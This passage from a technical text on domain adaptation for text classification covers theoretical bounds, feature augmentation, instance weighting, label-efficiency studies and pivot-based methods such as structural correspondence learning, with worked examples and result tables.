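No method can get around this by using unlabelled text. Two possible target domains could have exactly the same texts but opposite labels for 30% of them. A learner that has only labelled source text and unlabelled target text gets the same data in both cases, so it produces the same classifier. On each disputed text, that classifier is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two target errors sum to at least 0.30 and one of them is at least 0.15. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses the same kind of argument to show that matching the source and target text distributions can't create label information that the source lacks.

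Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined which assumptions are enough for adaptation to succeed without target labels. They considered three: that the two mixes of unlabelled text are similar, that one classifier in the family does well on both domains, and covariate shift. They proved that if either of the first two is missing, the other assumptions aren't sufficient, whatever the learning method. Covariate shift rules out contradictory labels, but it can't replace a good joint classifier because the family may be too simple for both domains. For example, one linear classifier may fit one part of a curved boundary well and another may fit a different part, without any single linear classifier fitting both.

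Reweighting gives more weight in training to source texts that resemble the target. Some pairs of tasks look identical in the available data, yet reweighting helps a great deal in one and does serious damage in the other.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), found that the amount of data needed for domain adaptation can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. But in some settings, most of that data can be unlabelled target text, and the labelled source sample doesn't have to be larger than ordinary learning requires.

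Adapting without target labels therefore means assuming that λ is small. That assumption is much less safe for hate-speech datasets with different labelling rules than for product reviews.

### How matching the domains can increase the error

The λ term in the bound depends on the encoder, so it can rise during training while the other two terms fall. Training an encoder to keep the source error low and make the two domains look alike therefore doesn't guarantee a lower target error.

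Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and are positive above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and are positive below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is right about every input in both domains, so λ is 0. Suppose an encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they can't be told apart. But source inputs are positive above ½, while target inputs are positive below ½. Any classifier is wrong about each number in exactly one domain, so its two errors sum to 1. λ is now 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target input.

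The equivalent for reviews would be an encoder that matches praise for saucepans with complaints about films. A domain classifier would see nothing wrong.

### The limit set by unequal class shares

In that example, half the inputs in each domain are positive, so a correct matching exists, but the encoder did not find it. When the class proportions differ between domains, no perfect matching can be correct.

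If the encoded texts have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier applied to them must mark the same share of texts positive in each. Let r be this share, and let p_S and p_T be the true shares of positive texts in the source and target.

- A classifier that marks a share r positive when the true share is p must be wrong about at least |r − p| of the texts. If it marks 30 texts in 100 positive and only 10 are, at least 20 of its labels are wrong.
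- So its source error is at least |r − p_S| and its target error is at least |r − p_T|.
- The distance from p_S to r plus the distance from r to p_T can't be shorter than the distance from p_S to p_T.

Therefore

source error + target error ≥ |p_S − p_T|

Suppose a moderation team trains a classifier on comments of which half are abusive, then applies it to a forum where 5% are. If the encoder matches the two domains perfectly, the classifier's error rates on them sum to at least 45%. A classifier that makes no errors on the training domain will then mark half the forum's comments as abusive, and at least 45% of its labels on the forum will be wrong. Flagging nothing would give an error rate of 5%.

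Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this result for two groups of people instead of two domains. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, give the same limit for adaptation, with an example from image classification. Suppose the source has equal numbers of cats and dogs and the target is three-quarters cats. A classifier that makes no errors on the source, and whose features have the same distribution in both domains, can reach at most 75% accuracy on the target.

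Real encoders match domains only approximately. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues cover this case with a general result,

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(encodings))²

where d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that runs from 0 to 1. One distance compares the class shares of the two domains and the other compares their encoded texts. The result applies when the labels are at least as far apart as the encodings. The closer the match, the higher the floor on the summed error.

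The floor is only about 0.10 for the forum example with a perfect match, whereas the simpler argument gives 0.45. Zhao and Gordon's version gives 0.45 for a perfect match and also covers imperfect ones. The errors sum to at least the gap in class shares minus the total variation distance between the encoded texts, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to the same set of encodings. If that distance is 0.20 in the forum example, the errors sum to at least 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25.

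Experiments support this, though none of these used text. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues applied adversarial training to three collections of digit images with different shares of each digit. Accuracy on the target rose quickly in the first few iterations, then declined slowly while accuracy on the source kept rising. Zhao and Gordon predicted high incomes from US census data, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women were high earners. As they strengthened the adversarial training that hid gender, the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners fell from 0.189 to 0.028, while the sum of the error rates for men and women rose from 0.275 to 0.360. Their theory sets a lower limit of about 0.17 on that sum at the final setting, so the limit explains only part of the error.

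The Amazon benchmark has balanced classes, which makes this limit exactly zero, so it could not hurt domain-matching methods in their main test. In the full collection, 8% of music reviews and 38% of software reviews are negative, so perfectly matching these two domains would force their error rates to sum to at least 0.30.

### Later refinements

Wu and colleagues proposed a looser match, in which encoded target texts can be more common than source texts in any region by up to a fixed factor. This keeps target texts in regions that contain labelled source texts but lets the class shares differ. In the forum example, harmless comments make up 95% of the target and 50% of the source, so the factor would need to be at least 1.9. The true target shares are unknown, so whoever trains the classifier has to guess the factor. Wu and colleagues also warn that the encoder may still place positive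 target texts among negative source texts.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) covers methods that match encoded texts across domains while keeping source error low. It calls them "fundamentally flawed" when the domains have different class proportions, and aims to match the encoded texts within each class instead. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) rewrites the bound with a divergence between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, rather than comparing texts alone. This divergence describes the problem better, but measuring it in a new domain requires labels that are missing there.

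Another version of the bound, from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, replaces λ with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. This difference doesn't depend on the family of classifiers and is zero under covariate shift, but like λ, it can't be estimated without target labels.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that the earlier bounds are too pessimistic because they describe the worst case. They average over all the problems a learner might face, weighted by how likely each is, and measure how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They prove that this uncertainty sets a minimum error for any method. Their analysis assumes covariate shift, so it doesn't cover two datasets whose annotators label the same comment differently.

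Much recent work still uses the older bound and sets λ aside. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) treats it as an irreducible constant, and *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) assumes it is "sufficiently small".

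## Adapting with some labelled target text

A modest number of labelled target texts can show whether any single classifier does well on both domains, which unlabelled target text can't. A random sample of 250 usually measures a classifier's accuracy on the target to within 5 or 6 percentage points. The same labels can also be used for training, and the practical problem in supervised domain adaptation is how to combine a few hundred of them with thousands of source labels, some of which are misleading.

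### The plain baselines

Suppose a team has 2,000 labelled reviews of kitchen appliances and 200 labelled film reviews, and wants a classifier for films. Daumé, in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2007), lists the obvious options, apart from using the appliance reviews alone:

- Train on the 200 film reviews and ignore the rest.
- Pool everything and train on all 2,200 reviews. The appliance reviews outnumber the film reviews ten to one and can swamp them.
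- Pool, but count each appliance review less. A factor of 0.1 gives the two sets equal influence. Daumé picked the factor by cross-validation, which means training several times with part of the labelled data held back and keeping the factor that does best on the held-back part.
- Train a classifier on the appliance reviews, run it on the film reviews, and add its prediction to each film review as one more feature. Then train a second classifier on the film reviews.
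- Average the predictions of an appliance classifier and a film classifier, and tune the mix on held-back film reviews.

Ciprian Chelba and Alex Acero (2004) used a slightly more elaborate method. Training normally includes a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. They pulled the weights towards those of the source classifier instead, so a word keeps its source weight unless the target labels contradict it.

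Daumé found the plain baselines "surprisingly difficult to beat", but most of them apply one setting to the whole source, even though some words carry over to the target better than others. For example, "excellent" is positive in both appliance and film reviews, while "unpredictable" is negative when it describes an oven and positive when it describes a plot.

### Three copies of every word

Daumé's method, feature augmentation, gives each word three features: a shared copy, a source copy and a target copy. If x is the list of word counts for a text, a source text becomes (x, x, 0) and a target text becomes (x, 0, x), where 0 is a list of zeros of the same length. This conversion takes ten lines of code, and an ordinary classifier then trains on all the converted texts together.

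In a film review, the effective weight of a word is the weight of its shared copy plus the weight of its film copy. In an appliance review, it is the shared weight plus the appliance weight. Here is what happens to three words, with invented numbers:

| Word | Shared copy | Appliance copy | Film copy | Total in appliance reviews | Total in film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unpredictable | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
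| excellent | +1.33 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +2 | +2 |
| shoddy (in no labelled film review) | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

A pooled classifier has only one weight for "unpredictable", and with ten times as many appliance reviews, that weight would probably be negative. With three copies of the feature, the word's weight can have opposite signs in the two domains.

Many splits would give the same totals, but training favours the one with the smallest sum of squared weights because of the usual penalty on that sum. For "excellent", putting the whole weight of 2 on the shared copy would give a penalty of 2² = 4, while the split in the table gives 1.33² + 0.67² + 0.67², or about 2.67. In general, if a word has total weights w_s in the source and w_t in the target, the smallest possible penalty is ⅓(w_s² + w_t² + (w_s − w_t)²). The last term penalizes differences between the domains, much like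 the penalty Chelba and Acero used, but Daumé's classifier learns both sets of weights at once, while theirs fixes the source weights first.

The "shoddy" row is the useful one for a team with few labels. The word never appeared in a labelled film review, but it still counts as a complaint in film reviews, at half strength.

The same factor of two appears in the kernel version of the method. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two texts are, and some classifiers need only these similarities. For plain word counts, it multiplies the two texts' counts of each word and adds the products. The new kernel is 2K(x, x′) for texts from the same domain, which match on two of the three copies, and K(x, x′) for texts from different domains, which match only on the shared copy. When the classifier classifies a film review, a labelled film review has twice the influence of an equally similar appliance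 review. The factor of two is arbitrary, and Daumé suggested tuning it.

The method extends to any number of domains, with one shared copy and one copy for each domain. It also doesn't depend on word counts. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) describes it as splitting each domain's weights into a shared part and a private part, and uses that description to build a version for neural networks.

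### Where feature augmentation lost

Daumé tested the method on tasks that label each word in a text, such as finding names, tagging parts of speech and grouping words into phrases. None of the tests was text classification (researchers later tried the method on abusive language too). Of 20 comparisons, feature augmentation came first or tied for first in 12. These are five of them, with the percentage of words that each method got wrong:

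| Target | Source only | Target only | Pooled | Pooled, weighted | Source prediction as feature | Feature augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts (parts of speech) | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 4.15 | 4.14 | **3.61** |
| Telephone conversations (names) | 2.08 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 | **0.32** |
| Science fiction (phrases) | 3.57 | 6.59 | 3.14 | **3.11** | 3.15 | 4.89 |
| Humour (phrases) | 5.78 | 9.13 | 5.71 | **5.19** | 5.20 | 6.30 |
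| Eight genres of prose merged (phrases) | 6.35 | 5.75 | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.81 | **4.65** |

The biomedical row shows the swamping problem. Training on about 950,000 labelled source words pooled with 11,000 labelled target words gave worse results than training on the target words alone.

Feature augmentation's eight losses were all on single genres from the Brown corpus, a collection of American prose, and plain pooling beat it on all of them. In five of the eight, feature augmentation was even worse than using the source alone. Daumé's explanation is that the source-only classifier beat the target-only classifier in all these genres. If a lot of source text is better than a little target text, the domains are probably close, and separate copies of each word mostly add noise. There was one exception, a set of news articles where source-only beat target-only but feature augmentation still tied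 for first. Checking whether source-only beats target-only is still easy, since it only requires training the two simplest baselines and comparing them on held-back target text.

### Weighting the source texts

Unlike feature augmentation, instance weighting leaves the features unchanged and gives some texts more influence than others. *Instance Weighting for Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Jiang and Zhai, 2007) distinguishes two reasons to give a source text less weight: texts like it may be rare in the target domain, or its label may be wrong there.

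Training minimises the average loss over the source texts, but the goal is a low average loss over the target texts. If the same text would get the same label in both domains, weighting each source text's loss by P_t(x)/P_s(x) makes the source average equal to the target average. This weight is the text's probability in the target domain divided by its probability in the source domain.

The weights can be calculated for the ten invented review texts that illustrated domain shift. "I loved it" was 15 in 100 electronics reviews and 25 in 100 film reviews, so its weight is 25/15, or 1.67. "Great value" was 10 in 100 electronics reviews and 5 in 100 film reviews, so its weight is 0.5. "Battery lasts for days" never occurs in film reviews, so its weight is 0. But "Wonderful cast" and "Wooden acting" make up 40 in 100 film reviews and never occur in the source, so there are no source examples of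 them to weight. Jiang states that the weighted classifier approaches the best one for the target only if every text that can occur in the target can also occur in the source.

Real reviews rarely repeat word for word, so they can't be counted this way. The usual substitute is a domain classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target texts. If the classifier gives a source text a probability q of coming from the target domain, that text's weight is q/(1 − q).

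This weighting goes wrong when the vocabularies barely overlap. Suppose the domain classifier gives 1,990 of 2,000 appliance reviews a q of 0.01 and the other ten a q of 0.995, perhaps because they mention a film. The weights are about 0.01 and 199, so the ten reviews have 99% of the total weight and the team has in effect trained on ten texts. The weights are also very sensitive to small errors in q. If one of those ten reviews had a q of 0.99 instead, its weight would drop from 199 to 99.

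Jiang and Zhai judged that estimating probabilities for texts with so many features was too hard, so they set this weight to 1 for every source text. Plank, Johannsen and Søgaard (2014), in *Importance weighting and unsupervised domain adaptation of POS taggers*, tried estimating the weights for part-of-speech tagging, adapting from financial news to emails, weblogs, reviews and other web text. They used weights from several domain classifiers, then 1,500 sets of random weights in case the classifiers had missed something. No set gave a significant improvement. In the web text, 22% to 30% of words had never occurred in training, compared with 11.5% in financial news, and weighting the training sentences cannot add missing words. When they used a dictionary to limit the possible tags for unseen words, accuracy rose significantly on all five targets. Words are less ambiguous in part-of-speech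 tagging than in sentiment, so weighting had less to correct, but missing words are just as much of a problem when classifying reviews.

Jiang and Zhai needed target labels to address the second reason, wrong labels. They trained a classifier on the labelled target texts alone, ran it on the source texts, and removed those where its prediction differed from the source label, starting with its most confident predictions. This is a crude test for concept shift. They tried it on spam filtering, with 4,000 public emails as the source and 200 labelled emails from each of three users' inboxes. Removing all the mismatched source emails raised accuracy from 0.631 to 0.811 for the first user. On classifying names in weblogs, removing all the mismatched source examples lowered accuracy from 0.705 to 0.660, probably because the few labelled target examples were not typical of the domain.

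Adding the 200 labelled emails to the training set worked far better, with an accuracy of 0.957 for the same user. Up-weighting them, by counting each one ten times, gave 0.964. Removing source texts as well was usually worse than up-weighting alone, and for names in telephone conversations it lowered accuracy from 0.936 to 0.895. Plank and colleagues also tried removing source texts and got no gain.

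### A classifier without its training data

All these methods assume that one team has both the source and the target data, which is often not the case. Social scientists score texts with commercial word lists and online services whose makers keep the training data private for copyright, privacy or business reasons. In *Modular Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Card and Jurafsky (2022) asked what such users can do with 250 labelled texts of their own, and what the makers can do in advance to help them.

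Their first answer is to correct for class shares. The classifier's score for each class is the logarithm of that class's share in the text's domain plus a contribution from the text itself. During training, the maker supplies the true shares for each training domain, so the learned weights only have to capture how a text departs from what is normal in its domain. The user then estimates the target domain's shares from the 250 labels and enters them, with no further training. The same correction turned the lukewarm review from praise into a complaint, but there the target shares were estimated from unlabelled text.

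The second answer is to fine-tune the maker's model on the 250 labelled texts. This requires access to the model's weights and usually a graphics processor. Different researchers also end up with different models, so their results are harder to compare.

Chen and colleagues tested both on four collections, each with five or six domains: news articles labelled by how they frame an issue (15 classes), research abstracts labelled by period (four classes), Amazon reviews (three classes), and a sentiment set that mixes airline tweets, general tweets, book reviews and two kinds of film review. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the others, and averaged the accuracy on the held-out domains. The RoBERTa model was the smaller version, an encoder from 2019.

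| Method | News framing | Abstracts by period | Amazon reviews | Mixed sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common class | 0.276 | 0.526 | 0.631 | 0.495 |
| Word counts, not adapted | 0.508 | 0.543 | 0.672 | 0.647 |
| Word counts, class shares from 250 labels | 0.515 | 0.564 | 0.714 | 0.690 |
| RoBERTa, not adapted | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.772 | 0.789 |
| RoBERTa, class shares from 250 labels | 0.613 | 0.599 | 0.772 | 0.819 |
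| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 250 labels | 0.683 | 0.615 | 0.785 | 0.831 |
| RoBERTa, trained on every domain including the target | 0.703 | 0.608 | 0.797 | 0.837 |

Switching from word counts to an encoder helped more than any adaptation of the word-count model. On mixed sentiment, RoBERTa did almost as well with 250 target labels as with the 2,778 to 9,002 used for the last row. On news framing, fine-tuning gained 8 points, while adjusting the class shares gained only about 1. Changing the shares moves the boundary between classes but can't teach a model what a word means in a new domain. Gradient reversal, which trains a model so that its features don't reveal a text's domain, cut RoBERTa's accuracy on mixed sentiment to 0.684, although it could be applied only among the training domains. Tran and colleagues, who had target text available, found that it lowered FinBERT's macro F1 on their small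 financial test from 0.902 to 0.796.

For word-count models, the user can also subtract each word's average frequency in the target text, so that "climate" counts for less in a collection of climate news. This needs no labels, and it improved results slightly when combined with the class shares. Used alone in the validation runs, it made results worse on three of the four collections.

The class-share correction needs few labels. On news framing, about 100 were enough to come within one point of the accuracy with the true shares. A user can also reuse the labels by estimating the shares on half, measuring accuracy on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. Labels used for fine-tuning can't also be used to test the model, so users need more of them to find out whether it worked. The biggest benefit, however, comes from the model maker's earlier training on the same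 task in other domains. On the research abstracts, fine-tuning a model trained this way beat fine-tuning a generic RoBERTa by a wide margin, even with 1,000 target labels.

### How many labels fine-tuning needs

Newer studies mostly put the figure in the hundreds, but it depends on what the alternative is.

Source data helps most when target labels are scarce, and the benefit disappears as more are added. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, measured this with word-fragment counts and a linear classifier on news topics in 16 languages, mostly African. For each target language, they used the other 15 as the source. Pooling source and target data raised macro F1 by an average of 0.20 with 25 target labels, 0.09 with 100, 0.03 with 400 and almost nothing with 800. With the full training sets, pooling hurt performance in nine of the 16 languages. Between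 review domains, source data probably remains useful at higher label counts, because a change of product is a smaller shift than a change of language. The number of target labels needed also depends on the task. Topic classification reached 90% of its final score with about 400 labels, while tweet sentiment was still improving with thousands in 11 of 12 languages.

Fine-tuning on very few labels can also fail. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) compared continuing to train an existing detector with starting afresh, in three languages. Continuing worked better when there were few labels. But in English, where 88% of the target texts were offensive, training on 200 or fewer labels repeatedly collapsed, with all three repetitions giving identical predictions. Results were stable in every language only at 500 labels. Skewed classes are probably the reason.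 On a forum where 5% of comments are abusive, 250 random labels would include only about 12 or 13 abusive comments, which is enough to roughly estimate the class shares but very little to fine-tune on.

The other alternative is a large language model that needs no target labels, which is harder to beat than the source-only baseline was in 2022. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), an encoder fine-tuned on 500 labelled pairs of texts beat the best prompting method at scoring how much politicians grandstand. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), which is about finding personal data in text, a fine-tuned encoder began to outperform a ready-made detector at 100 labels in French, German and Spanish and at about 500 in English. For hate speech, *Self-Train, Then Buy* reports that added human labels begin to beat the best method without them at 200 to 800 labels, depending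 on the pair of datasets.

On some tasks, fine-tuning on labelled text still works better than prompting. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 19 language models from 2025 and 2026 with the published 2023 scores of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. On sorting implicit hate speech into six types, RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.625 and the best language model, Claude Opus 5, had 0.597. RoBERTa also led by about 10 points on emotion. On stance, which is whether a text is for or against something, RoBERTa scored only 0.361 and the best language model scored 0.758.

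More labels of the same kind soon stop helping. When *Train After You Measure* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to sort one person's emails by type, the gain from another 100 labels fell below one point at about 300 labels, and the score then dropped slightly. Choosing which texts to label may help more. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, report that selecting which examples experts labelled reduced the data needed to fine-tune Google's classifiers for unsafe advertisements by orders of magnitude.

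## Pivot features: linking the vocabularies of two domains

A classifier trained on kitchen reviews has no weight for "page-turner", and reweighting those reviews can't supply one. Without labelled book reviews, the classifier can't learn directly whether the word is praise or complaint. But unlabelled book reviews are plentiful, and "page-turner" often occurs in them alongside words that kitchen reviews also contain, such as "excellent". Pivot methods use these shared words to match unfamiliar words with familiar ones that are used in similar ways.

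The first such method was structural correspondence learning. In *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*, Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006) said they believed it was the first adaptation method to use unlabelled data from both domains.

### Structural correspondence learning

The method needs labelled source text and unlabelled text from both domains, and represents each text by which features (here, words) it contains. It has six steps:

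1. Choose the pivots, which are features that are frequent in both domains and behave the same way in both.
2. For each pivot, train a linear predictor to answer the question "does this pivot occur in this text?" from the other words in the text. The pivot itself has to be left out of the input, because otherwise the predictor would simply look it up. No one has to label anything, since the text contains the answers.
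3. Put the predictors' weights in a matrix W, with one column for each pivot and one row for each other word. Each row then shows which pivots a word tends to occur with.
4. Compress W with a singular value decomposition, which factors it as W = UDVᵀ. The columns of U are patterns across words, in order of how much of W they account for. Keep the first h of them as the rows of a new matrix θ.
5. For each text x, calculate θx, which is a list of h numbers, and add it to the text's original features.
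6. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled source texts with both sets of features, and apply it to target texts that have had the same treatment.

In this toy example, the source domain is kitchen appliances and the target is books. It has two pivots, "excellent" and "terrible", and four other words. The weights are invented.

| Word | Where it occurs | Weight for predicting "excellent" | Weight for predicting "terrible" | First singular vector |
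|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | kitchen | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| page-turner | books | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| broke | kitchen | −1 | 1 | −½ |
| tedious | books | −1 | 1 | −½ |

The rows for "reliable" and "page-turner" are identical because both words tend to occur with "excellent" and without "terrible", even though they never occur in the same review. The first singular vector gives them the same value and gives "broke" and "tedious" the opposite value. Its singular value is √8, or about 2.83. The second singular value is 0 because the "terrible" column is the "excellent" column with the signs reversed, so one number per word captures the whole matrix.

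Each review now has one extra feature, which is ½ if it contains "reliable" or "page-turner" and −½ if it contains "broke" or "tedious". In the labelled kitchen reviews, the feature is positive in praise and negative in complaints, so the classifier gives it a positive weight, say 3. A book review whose only informative word is "page-turner" then scores ½ × 3 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 that the review is positive. Without the extra feature, the score would be 0 and the probability 0.5.

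The unlabelled text only sorts the words into groups, and the source labels determine which group is praise. The singular value decomposition could equally have produced the vector with all its signs reversed. The classifier would then have learned a weight of −3 and made the same predictions.

Real weights are much noisier than these, and there are hundreds or thousands of pivots, many of them near-synonyms. Blitzer and colleagues kept 25 dimensions and found that anything from 20 to 100 gave similar results. They used only the positive weights in W, which saved time and memory and improved results. In the toy case, this would keep each pair of words together but spread the pattern over two features instead of one. They also multiplied the new features by a constant to make their average size five times that of the original ones, because a classifier penalised for large weights otherwise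 makes little use of features with small values.

This approach handles words that appear in the target domain but not in the source domain. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) noted that theorists had concentrated on domains that have the same possible inputs or low divergence.

### The first test was on grammar

Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira tested the method on the same task as the A-distance experiment, adapting a part-of-speech tagger from financial news to biomedical abstracts. In one example, a tagger trained on financial news labels the noun "signal" as an adjective in the phrase "normal signal transduction". The pivots in this task describe a word's neighbours, for example "the next word is *required*". In the unlabelled biomedical text, "signal" occurs before "required", "from" and "for". In financial news, the words in those positions include the nouns "investment", "buyouts" and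 "jail", so the method treats "signal" like them.

They used 100,000 unlabelled sentences from each domain and took as pivots the words that occurred more than 50 times in both. After training on about 40,000 labelled news sentences, the tagger correctly tagged 88.9% of the words in 561 biomedical sentences, compared with 87.9% without adaptation, which is about 8% fewer errors. Accuracy rose more on words that never occurred in the labelled news, from 68.4% to 72.0%. A related method that used unlabelled text only from the biomedical domain reached 88.4% overall.

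The gain was also larger when there was less source data. With only 100 labelled news sentences, the method removed 19.1% of the errors.

A small amount of labelled target text helped far more than any of this. A tagger trained on only 500 labelled biomedical sentences, with no news text, was 94.5% accurate. Adding the predictions of the 40,000-sentence news tagger as features raised accuracy to 95.6%, and using those of the adapted version instead raised it to 96.1%.

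### Choosing pivots for sentiment

Frequency is a reasonable way to choose pivots for grammatical tasks, because common words such as "the" and "from" are good clues to the words next to them. But Blitzer and colleagues warned that pivots must also be diverse, because words like "the" alone would not help to tell nouns from adjectives.

Frequency alone is a poor basis for choosing pivots for sentiment. The most common words in reviews of any product include "the", "I" and "bought", and knowing that a word tends to occur with "bought" doesn't help determine whether it is praise. In 2007, Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira adapted the method to sentiment by choosing, from the words frequent in both domains, those with the highest mutual information with the source label.

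Mutual information measures how much knowing whether a word occurs reduces uncertainty about the label. For a word w and a label y, it is the sum, over the four combinations of w present or absent and y positive or negative, of

P(w, y) × log₂ [P(w, y) / (P(w) P(y))]

Suppose there are 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative kitchen reviews, and compare three words with invented counts:

- "Bought" occurs in 300 positive and 300 negative reviews. Its mutual information is 0.
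- "Heirloom" occurs in six positive reviews and no negative ones. It is a perfect signal when it occurs, but it rarely does, so its mutual information is only 0.003 bits.
- "Excellent" occurs in 150 positive and 30 negative reviews. It is sometimes wrong, but its mutual information is 0.034 bits, more than ten times as high as that of "heirloom".

This criterion favours words that are common and appear mostly with one label. It uses the target domain only to check that the word is frequent there.

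The 2007 version cut the error due to adaptation by 46% compared with a supervised baseline. Ziser and Reichart found a much smaller gain when they implemented the method for their 2017 comparison. It averaged 74.3% accuracy over the 12 pairs of Amazon domains, compared with 73.1% for a linear classifier with no adaptation. If that gain of 1.2 points were 46% of the loss, the whole loss would be only 2.6 points, and a linear classifier trained on the target domain would average under 76%. That is hard to believe when one trained on kitchen reviews already got 81.6% of electronics reviews right. Differences in the data may explain part of the gap. The unlabelled reviews were evenly balanced between positive and negative in 2007 but mostly positive in the rerun, which also tested on all 2,000 labelled target reviews instead of 400.

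### Spectral feature alignment

Pan, Ni, Sun, Yang and Chen (2010) replaced the pivot predictors with a graph in *Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification via Spectral Feature Alignment*. One side of the graph contains the pivots, which they call domain-independent words, and the other contains the words specific to one domain. The more often two words occur together, the stronger the link between them. Spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, then divides all the words into groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. The groups become extra features for an ordinary classifier.

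Suppose that "reliable" and "page-turner" each occur eight times with "excellent" and twice with "terrible", while "broke" and "tedious" each occur twice with "excellent" and eight times with "terrible". Putting "excellent", "reliable" and "page-turner" in one group and the other three words in another keeps 32 of the 40 co-occurrences inside the groups. Grouping the kitchen words "reliable" and "broke" with "excellent", and the book words "page-turner" and "tedious" with "terrible", would keep only 20.

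The main difference from structural correspondence learning is that the clustering groups pivots and domain-specific words at the same time, whereas the earlier method only describes the other words by their relation to the pivots. Pan and colleagues also proposed a different way to choose pivots, by taking words whose presence reveals little about a text's domain. This requires no labels, but it would select "bought" as easily as a sentiment word like "excellent".

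In 2011, a denoising autoencoder from Glorot and colleagues outperformed both methods on sentiment classification. It is a neural network that learns features by reconstructing corrupted text, and it uses no pivots.

### Predicting pivots with a neural network

Ziser and Reichart's 2017 model combined the two approaches. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from it. Their network compresses a text's non-pivot words into a hidden layer h of 100 to 500 numbers, but then predicts which of 100 to 500 pivots occur in the text instead of reconstructing the input. For pivot i,

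P(pivot i occurs) = σ(wᵢ · h)

where σ is the logistic function and wᵢ is a list of weights for that pivot. All the pivots share one hidden layer, so the network learns the compression during training, whereas structural correspondence learning trains each predictor separately and compresses afterwards. The hidden layer's values, before the logistic function is applied to them, then become extra features for the sentiment classifier.

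This version averaged 77.0% on the 12 Amazon pairs. It treats "great" and "excellent" as unrelated prediction targets. A second version improved on it by using the pivots' meanings, fixing each wᵢ to the pivot's word2vec embedding, a vector learned from the contexts in which the word occurs, so that similar words get similar vectors.

This helps because a review whose only pivot is "great" and one whose only pivot is "excellent" both lack "terrible", "awful" and "mediocre". The network can give all three a low probability only if h points away from their vectors, so the two reviews tend to get similar hidden layers although they share no pivot. In one of Ziser and Reichart's examples, one negative book review had the pivots "boring" and "waste of", and another had "dull" and "can't recommend". The second version classified both reviews correctly, while the first got one wrong.

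The second version averaged 78.1%. The best earlier system in the comparison, which added domain-adversarial training to a denoising autoencoder, averaged 76.1%.

The improvement was confined to positive reviews, though. Over the 24,000 test predictions, the second version correctly classified 1,538 positive reviews that the plain denoising autoencoder got wrong, and the autoencoder correctly classified 673 that the second version got wrong. On negative reviews, the autoencoder was ahead by 1,109 to 765. Ziser and Reichart attribute this to the unlabelled reviews, which had average ratings between 3.96 and 4.33 stars out of five and so gave the network far more examples of praise to learn from. The problem would probably be worse when using the method to find a rare class, such as abuse, because most of the unlabelled text will be harmless.

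### Taking word order into account

All the methods so far discard word order. Ziser and Reichart (2018), in *Pivot Based Language Modeling for Improved Neural Domain Adaptation*, illustrate the problem with a review of a salad spinner. The writer was "very excited" at first, found it easy to spin and thought it looked great, but was disappointed by how much water it left on the lettuce. The review is negative, although it has more positive pivots than negative ones. A method that only records which words occur in the same text links "easy" to "disappointed" as well as to "great".

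Their pivot-based language model (PBLM) processes a text one word at a time with an LSTM, a type of neural network that keeps a running summary of the words so far. An ordinary language model predicts every next word, but PBLM predicts the next word or two-word phrase only if it is a pivot, and otherwise predicts a "none" symbol. In the phrase "very witty great story not bad overall", the correct prediction after "witty" is "great" rather than "great story", which is too rare outside book reviews to be a pivot. The correct prediction after "story" is "not bad". The network learns to link "witty" in book reviews and "easy" in kitchen reviews to the same pivot, "great", and so to each other.

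PBLM first trains on unlabelled text from both domains. Its weights then stay fixed while a second network trains on the labelled source reviews, using PBLM's vector for each word as input. This second network is either another LSTM or a convolutional network, which detects informative patterns in short runs of words.

These are the average accuracies from the 2018 paper for the product domains and the airline reviews, all on the same splits:

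| Method | 12 product pairs | Products to airlines | Airlines to products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no adaptation | 73.1 | 69.9 | 62.4 |
| Structural correspondence learning, 2007 version | 74.3 | 73.0 | 66.4 |
| Denoising autoencoder, no pivots | 75.9 | 74.3 | 64.8 |
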